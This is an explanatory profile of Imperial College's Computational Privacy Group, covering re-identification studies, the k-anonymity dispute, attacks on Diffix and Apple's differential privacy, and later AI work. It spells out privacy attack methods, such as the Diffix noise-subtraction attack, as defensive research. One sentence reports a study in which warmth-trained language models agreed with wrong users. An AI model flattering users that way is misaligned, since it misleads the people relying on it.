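# Imperial College's Computational Privacy Group: its founding, people and research

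## How did the group begin?

The Computational Privacy Group is a research group at Imperial College London that began by studying how easily someone can identify a person in supposedly anonymous data. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye heads the group, which belongs to the college's Data Science Institute and Department of Computing. It has been called the AI Security and Privacy Lab since November 2025, and much of its current work concerns the information that AI systems reveal.

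The early work was about metadata, meaning records of behaviour rather than content, such as where and when someone used a phone or charged a card. Companies that want to share such records usually de-identify them first, by removing or coarsening names and other identifying details so that the records can pass as anonymous. Re-identification links a de-identified record back to the person it describes. De Montjoye measures this danger by unicity, the share of people in a dataset who can be singled out using a given number of known points about them.

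The group's later work on AI uses two more terms. A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a given record or text was in a model's training data. Memorisation is a model's retention of particular training examples rather than general patterns.

### From MIT to Imperial

De Montjoye took his doctorate at the MIT Media Lab under Alex "Sandy" Pentland, who uses large datasets to study human behaviour. In his thesis, *Computational privacy* (2015), he argued that anonymisation does not scale to data this rich. He also thought it was becoming hopeless to assess the risks of a data release in advance, because nobody can list everything that someone might later infer from it. His example was that the pattern of a person's calls and texts predicts personality traits up to 1.7 times better than chance. He still wanted people to use the data, and the thesis ends with technical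 ways of doing so.

Before moving to London, he was a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard with the political scientist Gary King and the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, and also returned to the Media Lab as a research scientist with Iyad Rahwan, according to MIT Media Lab's short profile, *Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye*. Harvard Privacy Tools Project's *Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye* dates the Harvard fellowship from 2015.

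De Montjoye was at Imperial by the end of 2016. *Meet the Data Scientists* (Donaldson, 2016), an interview for the winter issue of a student magazine, introduced him as "recently arrived from MIT", without mentioning Harvard. The group's starting date is harder to fix because the AI Security and Privacy Lab's news archive contains no founding notice. Imperial College London's *Algorithmic Society Lab* page says the Data Science Institute formed a lab of that name in 2017, with de Montjoye as director and several other Imperial computer scientists as members. The same page lists him as head of the Computational Privacy Group, so the two names overlapped. By early 2018, when he was about to become an adviser to the European Commission, Rutland's *Europe's competition chief appoints Imperial academic as top adviser* described him as head of the institute's Computational Privacy Group. The group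 probably took shape in late 2016 or 2017.

### The two studies he brought with him

His reputation then rested largely on two papers from his MIT years. He wrote the first, *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), with César Hidalgo of MIT and two researchers from the Université catholique de Louvain. According to MIT News' *How hard is it to 'de-anonymize' cellphone data?*, the team had 15 months of records on 1.5 million phone users in a small European country. Each record gave the cell tower a phone had connected to, the hour of the connection, and a random number in place of the owner's identity. Anyone holding the data could therefore follow one phone through the whole period without knowing whose it was.

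The researchers took a sample of phones, picked points at random from each one's history, and counted how many they needed before no other history in the dataset matched. Four were enough for 95% of the phones, and the hardest case took 11. Each point shows only that a person was within a couple of hundred yards of a particular tower at some time in a particular hour, and a few posts on Twitter could supply all four. Even when the records were blurred so that times were accurate only to within 15 hours, or places only to within 15 neighbouring towers, the researchers could still single out half the people.

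Two years later de Montjoye, Radaelli, Singh and colleagues (2015), with Pentland as the fourth author, did the same for credit cards in *Unique in the shopping mall*. They had the shop, day and price of every transaction made over three months by 1.1 million people at 10,000 shops in an unnamed wealthy country. Knowing the shop and day of four purchases was enough to single out 90% of the people. MIT News' *Privacy challenges* adds that two purchases were enough for more than 40%, and three for 94% if the attacker also had a rough idea of the prices, so rough that a $20 purchase and a $40 purchase counted as the same.

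The calculation is simple enough to do by hand. For each person, take a few random points from that person's history and find every history in the dataset that contains all of them. If there is only one, the points have singled the person out. Unicity is the number of people singled out, divided by the number tested. Here is an invented dataset of four cards:

| Card | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
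| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | bakery | restaurant | chemist |
| B | bakery | restaurant | grocer |
| C | bakery | cinema | grocer |
| D | bookshop | cinema | grocer |

Suppose that an attacker knows what each holder did on Monday. Three cards were used at the bakery and only D was used elsewhere, so unicity at one point is 25%. Tuesday's purchase distinguishes C as well, but A and B still match, so unicity at two points is 50%. Wednesday's purchase separates A from B, which raises unicity to 100%. (The real studies drew points at random for each person instead of using the same days for everyone.) The harm is that an attacker who has singled out card C with two purchases also learns the third. In the real data, the attacker would learn everything else that the person bought in three months.

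De Montjoye and his co-authors also checked whether coarser card records would protect people. In one version, they merged neighbouring shops into groups of 350, widened each day to a 15-day window and recorded prices only approximately. Four points were then enough to single out fewer than 15% of people, but with ten points the figure rose back above 80%. They concluded that such data could "probably not be anonymized by simply coarsening", and that privacy law covering only data with names, addresses and the like was inadequate for metadata.

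The risk also differed slightly between groups. Four points singled out 93% of women and 89% of men, and they singled out people with high incomes more often than people with low ones. How people divided their time among shops best distinguished these groups.

### The dispute over the card study

Within three months, Barth-Jones, El Emam, Bambauer and colleagues (2015) objected in *Assessing data intrusion threats*, a letter to *Science*. They pointed out that nobody had linked any card record to a name. The study assumed an attacker who already had the shops, dates and prices for a named target, and did not show how often anyone could get these details. They also argued that the 1.1 million customers were surely a fraction of the country's population, and that the records left out cash and other banks' cards.

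Suppose that a fifth person, who banks elsewhere and so isn't in the dataset, also went to the bakery on Monday, the restaurant on Tuesday and the chemist on Wednesday. Card A is still the only match in the dataset, but an attacker who has a name to go with those three purchases may have the fifth person's name. *Evaluating Common De-Identification Heuristics for Personal Health Information* would call the holder of card A "sample unique" but not "population unique", which would require that nobody outside the dataset matched either.

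De Montjoye and Pentland replied in the same issue with a case in which this hardly matters. A bank gives its customers' de-identified records to a retailer for analysis, and the retailer already has its own loyalty-card data. An attacker could also use receipts, public check-ins at restaurants and the locations that phone apps collect. They also disputed the assumption that an attacker cannot know whether the target is a customer of the bank, and said that cash purchases only meant the attacker would need a few more points.

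This seems right but incomplete. Someone who knows that the target is in the dataset can ignore everyone outside it, so a record that is unique in the sample is enough to identify the target. Without that knowledge, a unique record is only a possible match. Neither letter could show how common each situation is. The group later returned to the question of size. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, by Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, found that unicity falls only slowly as a dataset grows.

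A second objection, to the way the data had been coarsened, came from three data-privacy researchers at the Universitat Rovira i Virgili in Tarragona, whose comment *Science* published in March 2016. In the version they later posted, *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2018) called unicity a new word for "plain old uniqueness", which statisticians had studied for decades. They thought the card study had failed to anonymise its data because its method was poor. It had coarsened shop, day and price separately, using ranges fixed in advance, and a person with unusual habits can easily remain unusual after that.

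They proposed k-anonymity instead, a standard that Sweeney, de Montjoye's supervisor at Harvard, had helped introduce in 1998. It requires each record to match at least k−1 others on every detail an attacker might know, so the attacker has at most a 1 in k chance of choosing the right one.

With the four cards, merging "bakery" and "bookshop" for everybody makes C and D identical but leaves A and B unique. Pairing similar cards instead, and blurring only where they differ, which is Wednesday for A and B and Monday for C and D, makes every card match another and keeps most of the detail.

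Sánchez and his co-authors wanted to try this on the card records, but de Montjoye's team could not share them, for contractual and privacy reasons. *Supplementary Materials for How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization* (Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2015) instead uses nearly 4 million discharge records from Californian hospitals in 2009, with plausible invented values replacing those the state had masked. These records covered all of the hospitals' patients, which avoided the sampling problem. An attacker who knew all nine identifying fields, including age, sex, ZIP code and hospital, could single out 75% of the records. K-anonymity reduced this to zero. Even with k set to 2, where an attacker who knows every field still guesses right half the time, the method protected privacy better than the safest fixed-range coarsening and lost less information.

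In *Response to Comment on "Unique in the shopping mall"*, de Montjoye and Pentland (2016) dismissed this as a textbook example. They wrote that the hospital data bore no resemblance to modern high-dimensional datasets, on which such methods fail.

That argument depends mostly on the data being high-dimensional. A hospital record had nine fields to match, while ten thousand shops over about 90 days make some 900,000 possible pairs of shop and day. An attacker might know any of the pairs in a person's history, so all of them have to match somebody else's. The invented cards were easy to pair because each had three purchases and closely resembled another card. A real cardholder with a hundred purchases is unlikely to have such a close match, and blurring two such histories until they agree could leave an analyst with very little useful data.

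So the hospital test does not show that k-anonymity would have protected the card data. But the critics had a fair point about the study, because the failure of one crude method is weak evidence against better ones. De Montjoye and Pentland concluded that de-identification should not be considered a useful basis for policy at all, which went well beyond what the coarsening experiment had tested.

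The critics were correct about the word "reidentify". A person who is unique in a dataset can be identified by anyone who has accurate data points about them, a name to attach to those points and good reason to think that the person is in the data. The 90% and the 95% measure how vulnerable the records are to someone with all three, not how many people have them or what share of the customers somebody could actually have named.

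### Thinking like the attacker

Both rounds of the quarrel had centred on assumptions about what an attacker would know and do. At the end of 2016, de Montjoye told Donaldson that his approach was to play the attacker himself. "Good data privacy is like hacking", he said, and nobody becomes a good hacker by staying inside and building up walls. Much of his work involved developing the tools that someone would use to re-identify people, so that he could learn what a protection has to withstand. He wanted the protections to hold in bad times as well, with rules that would still make sense if people came to distrust their government.

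The Algorithmic Society Lab took up the same programme a few months later. Imperial College London listed "the design of re-identification and profiling algorithms" as the first part of the lab's mission, followed by safe ways to use behavioural data and measures of fairness in automated decisions. OPAL, an early project on safe data use, was run jointly with MIT and the telecoms companies Orange and Telefónica. The plan was to keep phone records on the companies' servers, behind their firewalls, and let national statistics offices in developing countries draw only statistics from them, starting with pilots in Senegal and Colombia.

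## Who has worked in the group, and who has paid for it?

The group had eleven members in July 2026, according to the AI Security and Privacy Lab's *Team* page: de Montjoye, nine doctoral students and a research fellow, Eman Maali. Maali had joined a year earlier after a doctorate at Imperial on the security of internet-connected devices. Several of the students had previously worked at companies such as Goldman Sachs, McKinsey, Deloitte and Meta. Most now work on the privacy of machine-learning models. Only Bozhidar Stevanoski still lists attacks on query-based systems, which keep a dataset in place and give analysts only aggregate answers to their questions.

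The AI Security and Privacy Lab's *Alumni* page lists sixteen more people, each with a year that seems to be when they left. Nine were doctoral students, two were postdocs, three were visiting students and two were administrators. Together the two pages list 25 researchers, including de Montjoye, over about nine years. The true number is a little higher, because some of the group's papers have student co-authors who appear on neither page.

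### De Montjoye's public posts

De Montjoye is now a full professor. He was still an assistant professor when PETRAS, a British research consortium on connected devices, put a profile of him online in 2019 or later.

On 1 April 2018 de Montjoye became a special adviser to Margrethe Vestager, the EU's Competition Commissioner, for one year. The post was part-time, Rutland reported, and he kept his teaching and research at Imperial. The lawyer Heike Schweitzer and the economist Jacques Crémer took the same role, advising on how competition policy should respond to digitisation. De Montjoye co-wrote the resulting report, *Competition Policy for the Digital Era*, according to the lab's older biography. He later advised Didier Reynders, the Justice Commissioner, on AI and data protection. The Belgian parliament also appointed him as an expert to the country's data protection authority. The lab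 now lists both of these as past positions, without dates.

De Montjoye influenced British law without holding an official post. In early 2018 Parliament was debating a Data Protection Bill that would effectively have criminalised the group's re-identification research. He raised this with officials and members of the House of Lords. According to Rutland, the government then amended the bill to legally protect researchers who test how well de-identification works.

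### Seven members and their work

Seven people besides de Montjoye wrote much of the group's best-known research. The table gives each one's role and the latest position on record.

| Person | Role in the group | Latest position on record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Luc Rocher | Postdoc, until 2021 | Associate professor at Oxford, since July 2025 |
| Florimond Houssiau | Doctoral student, until 2021 | Alan Turing Institute, July 2024 |
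| Andrea Gadotti | Doctoral student, until 2022 | Imperial, July 2024 |
| Ana-Maria Cretu | Doctoral student, until 2023 | Postdoc at EPFL in Lausanne, 2025 |
| Shubham Jain | Doctoral student, until 2023 | None after the doctorate, awarded in February 2024 |
| Matthieu Meeus | Doctoral student, since October 2022 | Still in the lab, July 2026 |
| Igor Shilov | Doctoral student, since October 2023 | Still in the lab, July 2026 |

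Rocher took a doctorate at the Université catholique de Louvain in 2019, with de Montjoye as a co-adviser, and then came to Imperial. Rocher's main subject was incomplete datasets, a problem critics had raised about the card study. Their first Oxford post, a lectureship, began in October 2021, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dr Luc Rocher*. Rocher has continued to work with de Montjoye since the move, and they wrote a paper together with Hendrickx. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* still lists Imperial as one of Rocher's affiliations.

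Houssiau studied applied mathematics at the same Belgian university and first worked on privacy during an internship at MIT. His main interest was differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that one person's data changes the probability of any output by at most a set factor. He also studied how people's contacts can reveal information about them. Gadotti, who trained as a logician, looked for weaknesses in query-based systems and worked on OPAL, according to Gadotti's page on the lab's website.

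These three worked together again, with Cretu and de Montjoye, on *Anonymization* (Gadotti, Rocher, Houssiau and colleagues, 2024), a long review of the field. It lists Houssiau at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and Gadotti at Imperial. According to the alumni page, Gadotti had left two years earlier. He may have stayed on in another role, or kept the affiliation he had when he did the work.

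Before joining the group, Jain was a founding member of Qure.ai, an Indian company that develops AI for medical images. He and Cretu studied client-side scanning, a proposal to have phones check pictures against known illegal images before encrypting and sending them. Jain wrote his thesis on the technique, calling it "a flawed solution" in the title. Cretu's thesis was broader and included a way to automate the search for attacks on query-based systems. She defended it in May 2023 and started at EPFL that November, according to her *News archive*.

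Meeus came to Imperial after mechanical engineering in Leuven, energy technology at Berkeley, computational science at Harvard and a data science job at McKinsey, according to the AI Security and Privacy Lab's *Matthieu Meeus* page. He has been the first author of most of the group's papers on what language models reveal about their training data. He has also published without de Montjoye, including a 2025 paper, listed on ML Anthology's *Meeus, Matthieu* page, on the privacy of synthetic text, which a model generates for use in place of real records. Shruti Tople, with whom Cretu had worked at Microsoft Research, co-wrote that paper.

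### What they took into AI safety

Rocher now leads the Synthetic Society Lab at Oxford, where the work has moved well beyond privacy. Two of its researchers led a study, published in *Nature*, which found that training language models to sound warm can make them less accurate and more likely to agree with users who are wrong. A newspaper report listed on the lab's *Luc Rocher* page put the loss of accuracy at up to 30%. The lab has also found that people who ask chatbots for medical advice do no better than people who use other sources, and that many standard tests for AI systems do not measure what they are supposed to.

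Cretu's work at EPFL is closer to the group's old concerns. Offenders use image generators to make sexual abuse images of children, and she is studying whether developers can prevent this by removing every picture of a child from the training data. The hope is that a model trained without pictures of children cannot generate them. Developers must first find those pictures among an enormous number of others, so in June 2025 Cretu and her collaborators released a dataset for testing how well software detects children in images and captions. They published their evaluation of the filtering itself in December. In an interview for EPFL's *Cyber-Defence Fellowships* (2025), she said she was driven by "curiosity and skepticism about big claims", and traced this interest to her doctorate.

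Shilov has worked on how to deal with what a filter misses. He was a software engineer for about ten years before coming to Imperial. At Meta AI, he led the development of Opacus, a library for training models with differential privacy, and designed the architecture of StopNCII.org, a service that helps stop people from sharing intimate images without consent, according to the AI Security and Privacy Lab's *Igor Shilov* page. In 2025 he joined the first cohort of the AI company Anthropic's fellowship for safety researchers, according to Cohere Labs' announcement of his talk, *Knowledge Localization for Capability Removal in LLMs*.

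His project there was about removing dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, from language models. The obvious method is to filter the training data, but filters miss some dangerous documents and discard some harmless ones. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instead reserve a small part of the model's internal components for the unwanted subject, and delete that part after training by setting it to zero. Text that a classifier confidently assigns to the subject changes only the reserved part. When the model trains on text that the classifier is confident is harmless, they switch the reserved part off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it. Text that the classifier is unsure about trains the whole model as usual.

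The method's advantage lies in how it handles dangerous text that the classifier misses. In experiments on small models, where the subject to be removed was Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the reserved part of the model, even though nothing forced it to. Deleting that part therefore also removed much of what the model had learned from the unlabelled text.

For a more realistic test, the team trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and treated biology as the dangerous subject. As intended, their model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data that did equally well on other subjects. Training was about 6% slower on general knowledge. Restoring the lost ability by training the model on biology again took 92 million tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 13 million for a leading method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model.

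That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because strict filtering also lasted for 92 million tokens. The method improves on strict filtering by preserving more of the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry. The model was also tiny compared with commercial ones, and Wikipedia's biology articles are only a stand-in for weapons knowledge. The project was Anthropic's rather than the group's. Shilov listed both affiliations, but de Montjoye was not an author.

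### Who paid

The lab's home page lists no funders, and neither the lab nor Imperial seems to publish a budget for it. Most of the public information about its funding comes from the funders.

The most clearly documented grant came from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. It funded Harpo, a project led by de Montjoye to build a free online tool that citizens, campaign groups and public bodies could use to judge the risk of re-identification. The ICO's *Imperial College London (ICL)* gives January 2020 as the project's planned end date but does not include the size of the grant.

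OPAL, the phone-records project, had several backers. An early OPAL note says the French development agency would provide €1.5 million for the pilots in Senegal and Colombia. But OPAL's *Status Overview* (2018) mentions two pilots of €1.5 million, so the total may have been €3 million, or the wording may be loose. Devex's *Open algorithms* also lists the World Bank as a supporter, and Flowminder's *OPAL programme* lists the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity.

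All of this money went to a consortium that also included MIT, Orange and the World Economic Forum, and Imperial's share is not public. The group did contribute staff. Axel Oehmichen, one of its first doctoral students, led the platform's development, and Gadotti and Jain worked on it. In early 2020 OPAL's founders asked the Flowminder Foundation, which analyses mobile phone data for development work, to develop the idea further. The French agency and the Hewlett Foundation funded that stage too, but the money went to Flowminder, so it should not count as the group's funding.

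Fellowships that former members won for themselves should not be counted as the group's funding. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, gave Rocher a £2 million fellowship, which pays for the Oxford lab, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Stewardship of Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*. Rocher's Oxford page also lists five years of funders, including the ICO and the Belgian national research fund. The Imperial lab's home page discloses less about funding, but the Oxford list covers only Rocher's work. The Swiss Cyber-Defence Campus pays for Cretu's post at EPFL. The only award Cretu's *About me* lists from her years at Imperial is a grant to attend a conference in 2022.

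The largest gap in the public account is who paid the doctoral students. The lab has advertised funded PhD positions to applicants from Britain, the EU and overseas, so the lab, the department or an outside funder had money for at least some students. Since students make up most of the group, whoever pays for their places probably pays for most of its research.

The group's links with companies are easier to trace. Houssiau worked on differential privacy as an intern at Google in 2019. Cretu spent nearly three months at Microsoft Research in 2022 and later published a paper with two of its researchers. Peter Romov, who joined as a doctoral student in November 2025, came from the same privacy team at Meta as Shilov, according to the AI Security and Privacy Lab's *Peter Romov* page. Internships and earlier jobs normally pay the person, not the group, but they can still affect the group's independence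 if students hope to work for the companies whose systems they test. Shilov's fellowship deserves the most attention because the group now studies the kind of model that Anthropic sells.

There is no sign that any company has paid for a favourable result, and the group has continued to attack commercial products. In 2022, Gadotti, Houssiau and de Montjoye published an attack on Apple's use of differential privacy. The group's need for data may be a greater constraint than its need for money. *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time* (Cretu, Monti, Marrone and colleagues, 2022), which had a co-author at Twitter, relied on mobile phone records that, like the card data, the researchers could not release. Whoever controls such records can decide which researchers use them, and other people cannot repeat the work on the same data. They can check part of that study because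 it also used a public dataset of Bluetooth contacts.

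## What did the group find about anonymised data?

### The sampling defence

Critics of the card study had argued that a unique match may still be the wrong person, because most datasets leave people out. Many organisations rely on this uncertainty and release only part of their records, so they can answer any match by saying that the record may belong to someone else with the same details. The US Census Bureau publishes 1% of its decennial census, and data brokers de-identify their files and then sell a portion, according to Scientific American's *“Anonymous” Data Won't Protect Your Identity*.

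*Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) calculates how likely it is that a record matching a person in an incomplete dataset is really theirs. The paper imagines a Californian health insurer that publishes the records of 1,000 of its 100,000 customers, with birth date, gender, ZIP code and breast cancer diagnosis. An employer finds exactly one record that fits an employee, John Doe, and reads that his recent treatment failed. The insurer replies that the record could belong to any of its 99,000 other customers or, if the employer doesn't know which insurer Doe uses, to anyone in California.

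The result depends on how rare Doe's details are. The researchers couldn't measure this directly from the sample, because most full combinations of details appear in it once or not at all. They therefore modelled the whole population from two things they could estimate fairly well even from a small sample: how common each value is by itself, such as each age or ZIP code, and how strongly each pair of attributes goes together (105 pairs for fifteen attributes). A Gaussian copula, a formula for joining separate distributions into one, combines these estimates to give the probability p that a random person has any particular set of details.

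In a population of n people, the chance that nobody else shares Doe's details is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The chance that a match is correct is higher, because a match is still right half the time if one other person shares those details. It equals (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / np.

Suppose that one person in 100,000 has Doe's details. Among the insurer's 100,000 customers, there is a 37% chance that he is unique and a 63% chance that the match is correct. One more detail that only a tenth of those people share raises the chance of a correct match to 95%. But if the employer has to consider all 39.5 million Californians, the match without that extra detail has only about a 1 in 400 chance of being correct, and the employer needs several more details to bring the chance back up.

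The researchers tested the model on 210 populations drawn from US census files, three surveys and a leaked register of Turkish citizens. They had every record for each population, so they knew who was unique. From a 1% sample, the model estimated the share of unique people with an average error of about four percentage points. It was also good at identifying which individuals were unique, with an AUC between 0.84 and 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was slightly overconfident, as 6.7% of the people it rated more than 95% likely to be unique were not.

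The group also applied its model to a famous case from the 1990s, in which Sweeney identified the medical records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, by his ZIP code, birth date and gender. Barth-Jones had questioned this match before he objected to the card study. Using the model, the group estimated a 77% chance that the match was correct. If the records had also shown that Weld had five children, the chance would have been 99.8%.

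According to the paper's abstract, 15 demographic attributes would be enough to re-identify 99.98% of Americans correctly. In the body of the paper, the figure is for Massachusetts, and it is an estimate from a 5% census sample, not a count of people actually identified. Fifteen attributes is not many by commercial standards. The credit bureau Experian, by the paper's account, sold access to a de-identified dataset with 248 attributes for each of 120 million American households.

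This result answers the critics' objection about people missing from the dataset, but not the one about how often an attacker would have the necessary details. The model also assumes that the released records are a random sample, which hospital records usually aren't. To correct for this, the researchers train the model on census data and then apply it to the hospital's patients.

The same mathematics can also support data sharing. *Measuring re-identification risk using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing* uses copulas to build an artificial population from health records, then calculates how often an attacker starting from a released record would find the right person. The aim is to manage that risk so that researchers can have the data, whereas Rocher and his co-authors wanted policy to move beyond releasing de-identified records. Their evidence is strong for records with many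 attributes but weaker for records with only a few, since even Weld had a 42% chance of sharing his three details with somebody else.

### Recognising people by their habits

An organisation that keeps records for a long time can change everyone's pseudonym at intervals, so that nobody can follow one person from month to month. In *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, Cretu and her co-authors tested whether this works for records of who contacts whom, using 35 weeks of calls and texts for 43,606 customers of a mobile operator. Their hypothetical attacker has one week of the target's records, from a later period than the dataset, and has to find the same person in the dataset under a different pseudonym.

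The researchers first summarised how each person behaved in each week, using measures such as the number of contacts and the share of contacts who account for 80% of the person's calls and texts. They did the same for the person's contacts. A neural network then turned each week into a list of numbers, called a profile. During training, they gave the network two weeks from one person and a week from someone else, and it learned to place the first person's two weeks closer together. To find the target, the attacker picks the person in the dataset whose profile is nearest to the target's.

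The new method picked the right person out of 43,606 in 52% of cases and ranked them among the ten closest matches in 77%. A 2014 method, which the team rebuilt for comparison, succeeded in 0.3%. When 20 weeks separated the attacker's information from the dataset, the new method still succeeded 24% of the time. With 16 weeks of information about the target instead of one, its success rate was 66%.

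New pseudonyms don't prevent this because the profile describes how often people call, when they call, and how they divide their interactions among their contacts, all of which stays in the records. Only a change in behaviour makes much difference. Accuracy dipped in weeks with a national holiday, when people left their routines.

The method was right 52% of the time only when the attacker had the calls and texts of the target's contacts as well as the target's own. A phone company would have these records, and an intelligence agency might. With only the target's direct interactions, which someone might copy from a phone, the method was right 15% of the time. The target was also always in the dataset. The team ran a second test on Bluetooth records of which phones came near each other, similar to those that Covid contact-tracing apps collect. The method identified 26% of people from their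 direct contacts, but the dataset covered only 587 students.

Even so, the findings matter for European law, which doesn't treat anonymous data as personal data. The Article 29 Working Party, a body of EU data protection regulators, had said that data are anonymous only if nobody can single out a person, infer facts about someone or link two records about the same person, which is what Cretu's method does.

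### Asking questions of the data

If records are this hard to disguise, the obvious alternative is not to hand them over. The group tried to build a system that works this way with OPAL, the phone-records project. Analysts send code to the operator, which runs only programs approved in advance. An approved program might count the phones in each district at each hour, and only the totals would leave the company. Orange's subsidiary Sonatel took part in the Senegalese pilot, and Telefónica in the Colombian one.

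The restriction to approved code matters because aggregate answers can still reveal information about individuals. An analyst who can ask anything can ask how many people with a certain unusual name have cancer. Refusing to answer questions about very small groups doesn't solve the problem, since the analyst can ask about a large group, then about the same group without one person, and subtract the second answer from the first. OPAL's approach limits such tricks, but every new kind of question needs a new program and another approval.

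The German company Aircloak developed a product called Diffix with the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. It let analysts ask as many questions as they liked and added a little random noise to each answer. Aircloak said that Diffix met the EU's standard for anonymity without the heavier noise and the limits on questions that differential privacy usually requires.

An analyst can normally average out random noise by asking the same question many times. Diffix's noise was "sticky", meaning that the same question always got the same noise. Its designers explain in *Diffix-Birch* (2018) that each condition in a question, such as "lives in ZIP code 48828", adds two layers of noise. The static layer depends only on the condition. The dynamic layer also depends on exactly which people the question selects, and is meant to prevent the subtraction trick.

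Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, found that the dynamic layer could reveal what it was supposed to hide. In their example, Bob is the only person in a database who is 37 and lives in ZIP code 48828, and the attacker wants to know whether he has HIV. The attacker asks two questions:

- How many people in 48828 do not have HIV?
- How many people in 48828 who are not 37 do not have HIV?

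The attacker then subtracts the second answer from the first, which always cancels the static noise for the conditions that both questions share. The dynamic noise for those conditions cancels only if both questions select exactly the same people, which happens only if Bob has HIV.

| | Bob has HIV | Bob does not have HIV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People selected | The same in both questions | Bob is in the first group only |
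| True difference | 0 | 1 |
| Layers of noise left | 2 | 6 |

A result far from zero therefore suggests that Bob does not have HIV. One pair of questions gives little evidence, but the attacker can get more by leaving out the ZIP code instead of the age, or by counting people who do have HIV. An attacker who knew five attributes was right about 90% of the time on an artificial dataset designed to suit the attack, but only 64% to 69% of the time on four more realistic datasets. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

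Aircloak acknowledged the flaw but said, based on its own analysis of public datasets, that the conditions for exploiting it were "so rare as to be practically non-existent". This argument had some merit for this version of the attack, because the attacker had to know that Bob was unique, and Diffix didn't report small groups, which blocked many of the necessary questions.

Three months after the first paper, the group added a stronger attack that avoids most of these problems. The attacker adds conditions that don't change who is counted, such as "age is not 15" in a question about 37-year-olds. Each condition adds new noise, and the attacker only has to check how much the result of the subtraction varies. It stays nearly the same if Bob has HIV, because the new noise cancels every time, and varies much more if he doesn't.

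Using this method, Gadotti and colleagues correctly inferred the secret for between 87% and 97% of the people they targeted in the same four datasets. The attacker knew between 6 and 40 other things about each person. The attack did just as well in a test where random values replaced the real secrets, so it wasn't just guessing from people's other characteristics. Limiting the number of questions is a poor defence, because a version of the attack that needed at most 32 questions per person was right 92% of the time, although it could target only 55% of people.

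This seems a good answer to Aircloak's claim about rarity, though the researchers attacked their own copy of Diffix, built from the published description, rather than the commercial product. Aircloak proposed a fix, and in 2019 the group thought this might stop both attacks but could create new vulnerabilities, because it also depended on the data. Diffix has since gone through several more versions, which the researchers did not test in these experiments.

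The group had helped to build its own query system, OPAL, so it was not a neutral party. The French development agency supported both OPAL and the Diffix study. The researchers called Diffix's approach promising but objected to relying on it alone. They wanted operators to log who asks what, look for suspicious patterns and perhaps charge for each question. They also suggested allowing only a small set of query conditions, which is close to OPAL's design.

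Differential privacy has a mathematical proof behind it, but the protection depends on how a company sets it up. *Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on Apple's system, which adds noise to data on the user's device before sending it to Apple. From repeated noisy reports, the researchers could infer which skin tone a user usually chose for emoji and the political leaning of the news sites they were likely to visit, especially for the most vulnerable users.

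### A defence for researchers

According to Imperial College London's account of the attack, the group submitted its first Diffix paper to a preprint site before telling Aircloak because it wanted protection from "potential cease and desist letters or other threats". The group e-mailed Aircloak straight after submitting the paper, which the site would not publish until the next day. One of Diffix's creators still complained about the lack of warning. The group answered that he had replied to the e-mail within hours without asking for a delay.

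The Data Protection Act 2018 created another legal risk by making it an offence, under section 171, to re-identify de-identified personal data "knowingly or recklessly" without the consent of the organisation responsible for de-identifying them. The amendment that de Montjoye had sought protects researchers who meet the "effectiveness testing conditions" in section 172. They must be testing how well the de-identification works, must not intend or threaten to cause damage or distress, and must reasonably believe that the test is in the public interest. They must also notify the Information Commissioner or the organisation responsible.

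This defence is narrower than a general exemption for research, because a researcher who is charged has to prove that its conditions were met. Most of the studies described here might not have needed it, because they used public datasets, linked one pseudonym to another or estimated probabilities without naming anyone. It matters more for tests of real releases. In Australia, for example, the health department published de-identified medical records for 10% of the population, and researchers re-identified some of them within weeks.

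### From rejection to measurement

In 2016 de Montjoye and Pentland wrote that de-identification was not a useful basis for policy. The 2024 review, *Anonymization*, is just as critical of the traditional techniques but more practical about what should replace them. Gadotti and his co-authors discuss query systems, synthetic data and differential privacy, and find no perfect solution. They recommend using these modern methods and continuing to attack them to check that the protection holds. After the group's findings on Diffix and Apple, it would have been hard for them to recommend any method without such testing.

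The 2025 paper on a scaling law deals with the old problem that an identification method may work when tested on a few thousand people but be much less accurate when used on millions. Under the Doe formula, if one person in a million shares a set of details, a match among 10,000 people is almost certainly correct, but a match among 10 million is correct only about one time in ten.

Rocher and colleagues give a two-parameter formula for how the share of correct identifications changes as the population grows. Rocher had already worked on a general model of this kind in a doctoral thesis, *Anonymization in the 21st Century* (2019). The formula applies to exact matching, where the attacker looks for a record that agrees on every detail. One use is browser fingerprinting, where advertisers recognise people by small details such as their time zone and browser settings.

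De Montjoye called the model the first "principled mathematical model" for judging how identification techniques perform at scale (University of Oxford, *Pioneering new mathematical model could help protect privacy*, 2025). A regulator could use it to show that a supposedly anonymous dataset is dangerous, but it can also show that an identification system that did well in the laboratory would pick out the wrong people in a large city.

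## How did the group come to test AI models?

### Letting a computer find the attack

Gadotti and colleagues found their attacks on Diffix by studying how its noise worked. Designing an attack this way can take experts months. Cretu, Cully, Houssiau and de Montjoye automated the search for attacks in *QuerySnout* (2022).

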